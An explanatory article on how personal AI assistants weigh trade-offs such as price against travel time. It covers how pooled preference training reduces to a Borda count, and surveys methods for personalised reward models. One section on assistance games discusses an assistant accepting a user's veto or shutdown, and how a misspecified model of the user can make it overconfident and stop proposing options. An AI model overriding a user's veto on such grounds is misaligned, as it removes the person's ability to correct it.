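# Preference differences and single-objective optimisation in personal AI assistants

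## Trade-offs, exchange rates and what an assistant optimises

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that advises one person or acts for them, for example by booking, buying or scheduling. Most of its choices involve trade-offs. A cheaper flight may take longer, and a hotel near the station may be noisier. To rank such options, an assistant has to apply some exchange rate between money, time, comfort and risk, even if nobody has written that rate down. Its users would not all apply the same rate. The quantity an assistant uses to rank options is its objective. People disagree about whether one objective can serve users with different exchange rates and, if it cannot, what should replace it.

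### What assistants do in late 2026

Several assistants that can spend their users' money reached the public in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8. Revell (2026) reported in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* that it can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments. OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which work inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. At first only subscribers on a $100-a-month plan could use Dots, but OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan on December 2, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

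Lola, which also appeared on September 29, covers only travel, restaurants and events. Two co-founders of the travel site Kayak launched it with backing from Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings, as Motta (2026) explained in *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI*. The headline of Dent (2026), *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, less precisely attributes it to Booking.com. Lola shows live prices and availability and takes the booking in the same conversation. Booking Holdings also has its own travel agent, which can now book every part of a trip, according to a November announcement by Vayo (2026).

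The makers promise assistants that adapt to each user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "learn what matters to you, get things done your way". Meta says that Muse learns its user's preferences over time, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse AI, A Personal Agent*. Lola asks follow-up questions and refines its suggestions during the conversation, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026). These are largely sellers' descriptions, and whether purchases made through these assistants match the buyers' own trade-offs has to be measured.

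Two of OpenAI's examples differ in how much they depend on an exchange rate. In one, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The television is the same, so nearly everyone would want the money back. In the other, the dot watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Two apartments within the budget will usually differ in rent, size and distance from work, and no single ranking is correct for everyone.

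A poor trade-off also differs from a plain mistake. 24matins retells the case of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy, which no user would have wanted. An assistant with the wrong exchange rate makes bookings that look sensible and would suit somebody else, so the user may never notice a problem. Asking for approval is only a partial safeguard. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval, but a user can approve the one flight on the screen without comparing it with lower-ranked flights.

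### Three flights and three users

Suppose three flights serve the same route on the same day and differ only in price and duration. Flight A costs $300 and takes 20 hours, B costs $420 and takes 14, and C costs $700 and takes 11. Three people each ask an assistant to book one. Their values of time, meaning the money each would pay to save one hour in a given situation, are $10, $40 and $120. The same person may pay little to save an hour they would spend asleep in a good seat, but a lot to save an hour that would make them miss a wedding.

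Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for an improvement in one attribute, such as duration. Flight B is six hours shorter than A, so the $10 user would pay up to $60 extra for it, the $40 user up to $240 and the $120 user up to $720. The airline charges $120 extra, so the $10 user should stay with A and the other two should move up to B. Flight C saves three more hours for another $280. Only the $120 user should accept that, because they would pay up to $360 for those hours. Shoppers already give assistants a rough figure for their willingness to pay when they set a budget for a product. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) describes shoppers letting an agent watch a product for weeks and alert them once the price falls within their budget.

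One can reach the same answers by adding the price of each flight to the cost of its hours:

full cost = price + value of time × hours

| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 user | $500 | $560 | $810 | A |
| $40 user | $1,100 | $980 | $1,140 | B |
| $120 user | $2,700 | $2,100 | $2,020 | C |

Economists usually reverse the sign and use utility, a number that is higher the better an option is for the person. Here utility is minus the full cost. An attribute's weight is how much it counts in that number. In the table, a dollar of price has a weight of 1 for everybody, while an hour has a weight of 10, 40 or 120.

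The best flight changes at two values of time. B costs $120 more than A and saves six hours, so A and B tie at $20 an hour. C costs $280 more than B and saves three hours, so B and C tie at about $93 an hour. B is the best choice for anyone whose value of time falls between those two points, so the assistant does not need the exact number. If it had estimated the $40 user's hour at $25 or $90, it would still have booked B. Errors close to a switching point also do little harm. Someone who values an hour at $19 and gets B instead of A is $6 worse off.

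If the assistant books the same flight for all three users, each user's loss is the full cost to them of that flight minus the full cost of the one that suits them best.

| Flight booked for everyone | $10 user | $40 user | $120 user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest (A) | $0 | $120 | $680 |
| The fastest (C) | $310 | $160 | $0 |
| The best at the average value of time (B) | $60 | $0 | $80 |

The average value of time is about $57 an hour, well within the range where B is the best choice. Booking B for everyone leaves two people slightly worse off than their own best flight would. Their losses total $140, compared with $470 if everyone is booked on the fastest flight and $800 if everyone is booked on the cheapest.

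Those sums, however, treat a dollar as equally important to all three people. Each loss could equally be counted in hours, by dividing it by that person's value of time. The fastest flight then costs the group 35 hours (31 of them the $10 user's) and the cheapest fewer than 9, which reverses the order of those two rules. B still has the smallest total loss, at under 7 hours, but the $10 user's $60 loss counts as six hours and the $120 user's $80 loss as only 40 minutes. The calculation for any one person is unaffected, but adding losses across people requires a judgement about how much each person's dollars and hours should count, which can't be derived from the flights themselves.

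How well averaging works also depends on whether a compromise like B is available. If B sells out, an assistant using the average value of time moves everyone to C, although two of the three users would prefer A. The $10 user then loses $310 and the $40 user loses $40.

### Three senses of "single objective"

People who object to a "single objective" may have any of three things in mind, and the flights help to keep them apart.

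Critics of single-objective optimisation may mean that an assistant considers only one attribute. An assistant that always books the cheapest flight, for example, ignores travel time, which leaves the user who values an hour at $120 worse off by $680. Counting travel time as well fixes this. An assistant that uses the average value of time already does so, so the complaint does not apply to it.

A single objective may mean one set of weights for all users. The average-value assistant works this way, counting both price and time but valuing everyone's hour at the same $57. The objection to it is preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences in how people rank the same options. Using different weights for different users would answer this objection. Adding attributes such as comfort, reliability and emissions would not, because the shared weights on them would still be wrong for someone.

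Or they may mean one number per option for a given user. Each row of the full-cost table is such an objective, since it combines price and duration into a single figure for one person. Engineers call this scalarisation and usually do it with a weighted sum. The objection is that some of what a person cares about doesn't fit into such a sum. The $40 user might have a rule against flying overnight before an important meeting, whatever the discount. Or they might not know whether an hour is worth $15 or $30 to them. A is best at $15 and B at $30, and there is no fact yet for the assistant to find. This difficulty would remain even if everyone had identical preferences.

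So an argument against one of these may not apply to the others. The $680 loss is the difference between two single numbers, the $120 user's full costs for A and for C, so it doesn't show that no single number captures what a person wants. Anyone who uses it to argue for personal weights has accepted one number per option for that user. An assistant could also rank by one attribute without using the same weights for all users, for example by sorting by price for one client and by duration for the next. It would still ignore the other attributes for both clients, but the complaint that it ignores differences between them would be much weaker.

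### Inferring weights from choices

Few people could state their value of time if asked, so researchers often infer it from what people choose. A standard tool is the logit choice model, which economists have applied to travel since the 1970s. It makes better options more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. Each flight gets a score V, which falls as price and duration rise:

V = −(a × price + b × hours)

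Here a is the weight on a dollar and b the weight on an hour. The probability that the person picks B is then

P(B) = exp(V(B)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + exp(V(C))]

where exp is the exponential function, and the formulas for A and C have the same form. To fit the model, a researcher collects many choices and looks for the a and b that make those choices most probable.

The ratio of the two weights is the person's exchange rate between time and money. Shortening a flight by one hour raises V by b, and adding x dollars to its price lowers V by a × x. These changes cancel when x equals b/a, so b/a is the dollar value the person places on an hour. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.4, that value is $40, and the model gives B a probability of 67%, A 20% and C 13%. Doubling both weights leaves the ratio at $40 an hour but raises B's probability to 88%, because the overall size of the weights describes how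 reliably the person's choices follow that exchange rate.

That separation breaks down when the choices come from different people. Suppose each of the three users picks their own best flight, so that A, B and C each get a third of the choices, and we fit one logit model to those choices as if one person had made them. To match those shares, the model must make all three flights equally attractive. A and B are equally attractive only at $20 an hour, and B and C only at $93, so the best fit sets both weights to zero. The model then predicts that the user chooses at random, even though all three people chose with perfect consistency.

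Much the same mathematics enters the training of the language models inside assistants. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, usually itself a neural network, to give every response a score r, such that the scores account for the recorded preferences through a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

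P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

This is the logit model with two options. Training adjusts the network to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under the formula, so a response that usually wins its comparisons gets a high score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

The basic form of the formula doesn't account for who judged the responses. It works on pooled preferences, which are comparisons from many people treated as if one person had made them. If the three users compare every pair of flights, B beats both A and C, and A beats C, each by two to one. The fitted scores therefore rank B first, A second and C last for everybody. Each comparison also counts equally, however much is at stake. The $120 user's preference for C over A is worth $680 to them, but the $40 user's opposite preference,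 worth $40, cancels it out.

A reward model takes the prompt into account, so a user who writes that an hour is worth $120 to them may still get C. Pooling probably matters most for the default trade-off, which an assistant applies when the user hasn't stated one.

### Four views of what to optimise

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what the assistant should do. Some think one well-chosen set of weights can serve every user, since a compromise such as B is only slightly worse for each of them and the assistant doesn't have to study anyone. Others want the assistant to learn a separate objective for each person from what that person says and does, so that it books A for one user, B for another and C for the third without their having to ask. Others would keep price, time, comfort and the rest as separate objectives and let users set the weights. Still others would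 have the assistant leave certain trade-offs to the user, by listing the three flights with their prices and hours and letting the person who has to pay and travel choose.

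## The view that one objective can serve all users

An assistant that books flight B for all three travellers doesn't have to know anything about them. Supporters of a single shared objective see this as a good model for assistants in general. Users can still want different things, because the assistant starts from one well-chosen set of weights and departs from it when a user asks, for instance by typing "get me there early, whatever it costs".

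Most people book only a few flights a year, so an assistant has little evidence of how much they value their time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call it infeasible to fit a separate model to each user from such sparse data. When a new user types "book me a flight to Lisbon", the assistant has no past choices to learn from but still has to rank the flights, and weights that suit most people are a sensible guess.

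Shared weights are also easier to check. An auditor can send the assistant the same request with a range of prices and work out how much it will pay to save an hour, and the answer holds for everyone who makes that request. With personal weights, the auditor would have to repeat this for each user, and a strange booking could be a fault or could reflect the user's unusual taste. Shared weights also require less profiling. A company that never works out which customers pay freely to save time can't sell that information or lose it in a breach. Two people who type the same request also see the same flights in the same order, whereas weights learned from past purchases would partly track income.

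*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single policy for all users may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. For example, an assistant should tell a buyer that a child's car seat has been recalled, even if the buyer dislikes warnings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

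OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, rests on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and therefore wants models to follow this chain of command instead of their own idea of what benefits humanity.

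One text for all users, with room for each to override it, is close to the shared-objective view, but the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec moves some way from it. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on each user's preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It also added guidance on using conversations and memories as evidence of what a person wants. These changes describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which makes them of little help with difficult cases. One such case is a user who is choosing between a $420 flight and a $700 one and has not stated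 a preference. If the user has formed no intention about what an hour is worth, faithfulness to intent gives a model little guidance.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They also want Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions rather than carry out every instruction literally. They accept the auditor's point that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer judgement because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They favour firm rules mainly where errors would be very serious. By that test, the case for a fixed value of time in everyday bookings is weak, while the case for a fixed limit on spending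 without approval is stronger.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

If one set of weights has to serve many people, someone must decide how to combine their interests. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classical argument for a weighted sum of utilities in 1955. He considered lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and assumed that each person ranks them by expected utility: the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. He assumed that a planner who chooses for the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility. Finally, if every member of the group is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility W then has to take the form

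W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. The reasoning is short. Two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility must have the same W, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Now toss a coin between any two lotteries. Each person's expected utility lands halfway between its two values, and so does W. A function that always turns halfway points into halfway points in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the planner also prefers whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

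Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, so equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how to compare different people's scales. The same problem arose in the flights example, where the ranking of two bad defaults depended on whether we added up dollars or hours. The theorem's assumptions are also open to dispute. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner with one indivisible good and two equal claimants may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to picking one of them, a preference Harsanyi's planner can't have.

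Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't support giving everyone the same booking. Giving A to the $10 user, B to the $40 user and C to the $120 user is also an outcome, and it has a higher weighted sum than giving everyone B under any positive weights. The sum supports a shared default only when the assistant can't tell its users apart.

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar formula in work on training. They looked for ways of combining users' rewards that give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices, and proved that only weighted sums do this, up to a constant. Choices reveal the differences between a person's rewards but not their level. Adding five to all of one user's rewards leaves that user's choices unchanged but can change who counts as worst off, so users' choices don't determine how a rule that helps the worst-off user would rank the options.

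### When the majority and the average disagree

Developers who train on comparisons don't observe anyone's utility, so their training may not yield Harsanyi's sum. Suppose an assistant needs a default hotel rate and can choose X, which is non-refundable, or Y, which is flexible and costs $10 more. Of 100 users, 60 never change their plans and gain $10 from X. The other 40 cancel so often that X leaves them $50 worse off on average. Choosing X for everyone saves the first group $600 and costs the second $2,000, so the average user is $14 better off with Y (if a dollar counts equally for all of them). But if all 100 users say which rate they prefer, X wins by 60 to 40. A reward model fitted to those answers scores X above Y by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and training then steers the assistant towards X.

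The vote would be 60–40 for X whether X cost the other 40 users $5 each or $5,000 each. X is the better default only if they lose less than $15 each, and the vote doesn't show whether they do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a similar failure in an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to leave the grant out. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students miss information they need to plan how to pay for college.

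### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but doesn't reach the reward model. In the hotel case, how often a user cancels is hidden context. They proved that a reward model trained on preference data with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen option from the same set.

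Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best fit, nudging the score of an option y up or down no longer helps, which happens only when the model's predictions about y are right on average:

average over z of P(y preferred to z), as predicted = average over z of P(y preferred to z), as observed

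Here z runs over all the options, and y against itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side depends on y only through y's score, and rises with it, because a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every z. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each option any score. Less flexible models can do worse, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which training ranks one response above another that everyone prefers.

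With two options, the Borda count follows the majority. It ranks the three flights B, then A, then C, as the pooled comparisons did. For each person, the Borda count replaces an option's utility with the share of options it beats, so the size of the $120 user's loss on A makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think it is always bad to give strong preferences less weight in this way, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

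They also identify a condition under which the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking. People's departures from the average must be independent across options and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for each option. This condition might hold for a choice between similar restaurants, but it fails for the hotel rates because users differ far more over the non-refundable rate than over the flexible one.

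The count also depends on which other options are in the set. If a rate Z is added, identical to Y except for a $5 booking fee, the 60 rank the rates X, Y, Z and the 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X still beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. Y loses to X but beats Z unanimously, for an average of 70%, so the reward model now scores Y highest, although no one has changed their mind about X and Y. The new answer happens to be the better one, but adding a copy of X with a surcharge would have increased X's lead. The 60 could also restore X to first place by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y.

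Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. They estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center questions, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. They also show that pooled training can favour a poor compromise. In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Pooled training ranks medium-length summaries first, even though they have the lowest average reward.

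### What anonymous comparisons leave out

If people always pick what they prefer, a better method can't recover the average from the same votes, as the hotel case suggests. If choices are noisy, as in a logit model, people with more at stake choose more consistently, so their choices carry some information about how much they care. Suppose each dollar has a weight of 0.1 in the model. The 60 users then pick X 73% of the time, and the 40 pick it less than 1% of the time. In this example, X gets only 44% of the pooled choices, and the reward model correctly ranks Y higher.

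But X would get the same 44% share if 36 users gained $100 from it and 64 lost $19.27, and it would then be better by about $24 on average. Shirali and colleagues proved that with at least two options and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it collects. Halpern and colleagues note an exception when choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility, but this doesn't cover the logit model, whose curve flattens as the difference grows.

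These theorems allow people to have any utilities, but prices narrow the possibilities. A developer could offer X at various discounts and record how many people still choose Y. This would show how large a discount different people need to choose X, even if each person answered only once. Few comparisons between chatbot responses involve prices, so this remedy suits bookings better than most of the data behind today's reward models.

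### How much users can lose

A method that can't always find the best option may still come close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how close using distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had. The paper scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and uses β for how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone comparing an option worth 1 to them with an option worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

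If each person contributes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who get full utility from one option and nothing from the rest, and a large majority who very slightly prefer everything else. They choose the sizes of the groups so that every comparison comes out at 50–50. The data then look like coin tosses, and no method can tell which option the minority needs.

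Training a reward model and then optimising against it without restriction has a distortion of at most the square of that expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Its distortion equals the lower bound. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the version they started from, which widens the gap between the two methods.

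| | No restriction | Kept close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then optimisation | between about β and a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

These are worst cases, and the users of a travel assistant may be much easier to serve. A method with an optimal guarantee can also still give the wrong answer in a particular case. With the original 60–40 vote, Nash learning would choose the non-refundable rate too.

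### What the proposed repairs fix

Developers can address the missing information by collecting several comparisons from each person. In both noisy hotel populations, people pick X 44% of the time. If a developer asks everyone twice and links each person's answers, 32% choose X both times in the first population and 37% in the second, so the developer can tell the populations apart. Shirali and colleagues use such linked pairs to estimate how much people disagree and partly correct the training for it, without identifying anyone. Halpern and colleagues review research finding that, under further assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person can reveal the full mix of user types. A developer could then maximise the average or choose an objective that protects minorities more.

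If annotators are labelled by user type and a representative of every type judges each pair, Shirali and colleagues can recover the policy with the best average reward by training only on the pairs where all of them agree. This works because the odds of everyone choosing X over everyone choosing Y are the product of the individual odds, whose logarithm is the sum of the utility differences. But the method discards a lot of data. In the noisy hotel example, a panel of three people who never cancel and two who often do would agree about 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three types, no consistent method that trains the assistant directly on such judgements can use the disagreements. In their test with three simulated types of user, the approach raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They suggest that training a reward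 model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical, but a developer who has done that already has much of what personalisation requires. Someone must also still choose Harsanyi's weights, which they call a social and policy question.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a less demanding safeguard for data without labels. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people may disagree about it. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of their model, which used the low end of each range as the score, did so 13% of the time. This method detects contested defaults and allows caution about them, but it doesn't recover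 the average.

Limiting how far optimisation moves a model from its original version addresses a different problem, the loss of variety in its responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the extreme case with no limit, in which the model always gives the top-scoring response and ignores minority preferences. Suppose an assistant originally books X and Y equally often. With the scores from the 60–40 vote, gentle optimisation raises X to 60% of bookings, and optimisation ten times as strong raises it to 98%. The gentle version keeps more variety, but it still moves the assistant in the wrong direction, and which user gets the flexible rate is a matter of luck. Gölz and colleagues' exponential bound shows that a limit can also make matters worse. In their example, one option is common in the comparisons but very rare in the original model's responses. The reward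 model fits comparisons with that option well at the expense of the others, and the limit then confines the assistant to the options that the reward model has ranked badly.

A user who writes "my plans often change" gives the reward model context it lacked, and the assistant can book the flexible rate for that person without learning anything about the other 99. This remedy is part of the shared-objective view, and it works better the more people use it. Suppose X is the default and some of the 40 speak up. Once at least 28 have, the remaining 12 or fewer lose no more than $600 between them, which the gains of the 60 cover, and the majority's choice becomes a reasonable default for everyone who has stayed silent. Someone with $50 at stake has more reason to speak up than someone with $10. But they have to know that the assistant made a trade-off on their behalf, and a non-refundable booking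 looks sensible until they need to cancel.

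## The view that each user needs an objective learned for them

Hotel guests who never cancel and guests who often do can disagree about a non-refundable rate without either group being wrong. Pooled training fits one score to all of them and treats whatever that score can't explain as noise. People who want a learned objective for each user see the disagreement as information. An assistant that tracks who gave which answer can book the cheap rate for one guest and the flexible rate for another. It also spares people with unusual needs from explaining them in every request.

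The idea predates today's assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed that a system should learn a reward function by interacting with its user and then optimise it, because users often understand their own goals only implicitly.

The main obstacle is getting enough data from each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) says that a separate reward model for each person would typically need thousands of that person's comparisons. Its method, PReF, needs fewer because it learns most of the model from other people's data.

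### Personal weights on shared features

PReF assumes that people care about the same few things but to different degrees. A neural network turns each response y to a prompt x into J numbers, called features, which are the same for everybody. Each user i has J personal weights, and their reward is the weighted sum

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y)

where the φs are the features, the λs are the weights and the last term is the J-th. The probability that user i prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with rᵢ in place of the shared score. The flights already have this form, with minus the price and minus the hours as features and the logit model's a and b as weights.

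To train the model, developers collect comparisons labelled with who made them and arrange them in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Most cells are empty. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, finds rough initial weights and features whose products approximate the table. Training then adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Developers start from these estimates because weights and features multiply each other, so training from random values often settles on a poor solution.

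For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the J weights are unknown, so ordinary logistic regression can estimate them. At each step, PReF picks the question whose answer it can predict least reliably from the user's answers so far. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. With users simulated by language models, PReF beat a shared reward model after five answers.

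The learned weights may not mean anything to the user. With suitable weights, a model with the features "price plus hours" and "price minus hours" can make the same predictions as one with price and hours. Someone who asked to see their value of time might therefore get a list of numbers that doesn't show it. A developer of a booking assistant can avoid this by fixing price and duration as features in advance, since every listing states them.

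### Placing a traveller among three flights

If a traveller always picks what suits them best, choosing B over A shows that they value their time at more than $20 an hour, and choosing B over C shows that they value it at less than $93. That is enough to make this booking, but it leaves a wide range of possible values for the next one. A useful third question would test a value inside that range, such as $50 an hour, by asking whether they would pay $200 to save four hours.

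Real answers are noisier. Suppose a dollar has a weight of 0.01, as in the earlier logit example. The $40 user then picks B over A 77% of the time and B over C 83% of the time, so they give both right answers only 64% of the time. An assistant that initially assigns equal probability to the three users, then receives the answer "B" twice, should update those probabilities as follows.

| | $10 user | $40 user | $120 user |
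|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After B over A | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| After B over A and B over C | 26% | 50% | 24% |

Without noise, the last row would be 0%, 100% and 0%. The first answer makes the $120 user the most likely, because that user almost never picks A, and the second answer corrects this. Repeating the two questions would help if the errors were independent, but a traveller who misreads a 20-hour journey as 12 hours will probably misread it again.

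Very consistent answers cause a different problem: larger weights always make them more probable, so a fit without any restraint implies that the traveller never errs. The penalty on large weights prevents this. In PReF, it pulls a new user's weights towards zero, and zero weights describe someone who is indifferent between all options. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each user's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, and penalises the two separately. A user who has answered no questions then gets the population's trade-off, which is a more sensible default for a booking.

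### Blends, ideal points and latent variables

LoRe, which Bose and colleagues released in 2025, also gives each user weights on shared reward directions, but the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. It therefore models each user as a blend of a few typical judges. With only one direction, all users get the same ranking, so LoRe can't represent two people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues tested it on artificial users, many of whom disagreed, and LoRe with one direction predicted 51% of choices, which is close to guessing. Their own model, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with one direction, and LoRe needed two directions to match that.

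PAL places each user at an ideal point in a space shared with the responses and ranks responses by how close they are to it. This suits attributes of which people want a certain amount. A traveller who likes to leave at about ten in the morning doesn't want the earliest departure or the latest, and a single weight on departure time can't express that. The difference from PReF is smaller than it looks, though. If u is the ideal point and y the option, the squared distance between them is

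|y − u|² = |y|² − 2u·y + |u|²

The last term is the same for every option, so ranking options by closeness is the same as ranking them by 2u·y − |y|², which is a personal weighted sum plus a term that all users share.

Poddar and colleagues' Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from 2024, uses two networks. The encoder summarises some of a user's comparisons in a short list of numbers, called a latent variable, with a margin of uncertainty. The decoder combines the latent variable with the prompt and the response to produce a score, without assuming that features add up. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises latent variables that are far from a standard bell curve. The model needs no fitting for a new user, because the encoder processes their comparisons directly.

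### Assistance games

A developer must still decide what the assistant should do while its estimate of the user is poor. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues made this part of the problem in 2016, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine play together and receive the same payoff, which is the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward's parameters θ, such as their value of time. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it after whatever the person does:

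P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The machine then does whatever gives the person the highest expected reward across the values of θ that remain possible. The person may also choose actions that teach the machine, such as turning down a good flight because accepting it would mislead the machine about what they prefer.

In this framework, a question is an action whose benefit is weighed against the bother of answering it. If the assistant thinks the three travellers are equally likely, its best booking without asking is B, with an expected loss of about $47. Two perfectly reliable answers would remove that loss, so the questions are worth asking if the traveller would pay less than $47 to avoid them. With answers as noisy as those above, the expected loss falls only to about $33, which makes the two questions worth about $13. A traveller who dislikes questions may then be better off without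 them.

The same reasoning gives the assistant a reason to accept a veto. Suppose it holds a ticket for flight A and could switch to C. Switching would cost the $10 user $310 and the $40 user $40, but gain the $120 user $680. Switching without asking is worth $110 on average, while proposing the switch and letting the traveller refuse is worth $227, because the two who would lose say no. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this for a machine that a person can switch off. If the person always decides correctly, leaving the decision to them is at least as good as acting without asking or doing nothing.

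The result is weaker when the person makes mistakes. It can also fail when the machine's model of the person is wrong, as Ryan Carey objected in 2018. Suppose the assistant considers only how much a traveller values time, and the traveller turns down C because it leaves at midnight. The assistant will conclude that the traveller puts a low value on time, and may become confident enough to stop proposing fast flights. More refusals of overnight flights would make it even more confident.

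### When a personal model collapses into a shared one

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often fails to use the latent variable meant to capture each user's tastes. The encoder gives every user practically the same latent variable, and the decoder scores responses without it. Kim and Kim suggest two causes. A few noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress into a useful summary, and the decoder can already explain most choices from the prompt and the response. Since training also penalises distinctive latent variables, it is easier for the model to fit the data by ignoring differences between users.

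One test for collapse is to reverse all of a user's choices, so that someone who always took the cheaper flight now always takes the more expensive one. The encoder should describe these two users very differently, but a collapsed encoder described them identically. In a working model, the average values in the latent variable changed sign while their uncertainty stayed the same. Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) trains the encoder to produce this pattern. It also allows more complex latent variables and adjusts how strongly they affect the score.

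Kim and Kim tested the methods on simulated users who each cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods predicted these shares of choices:

| | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength tested. With two types, it did not collapse at the setting in the table, but it predicted no better than the shared reward. Differences between users' latent variables therefore do not guarantee a useful personal model, so a developer has to compare the personal model's predictions with those of a shared one.

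### How the training users must differ

The shared features also have to be learned from somebody's choices. If every traveller in the training data valued an hour at $40, a model that didn't start with price and hours as features could explain all their choices with one number, the price plus $40 for each hour of travel. It wouldn't need to separate price from duration. That would work for these travellers, but the model couldn't represent the preferences of a newcomer who values an hour at $10.

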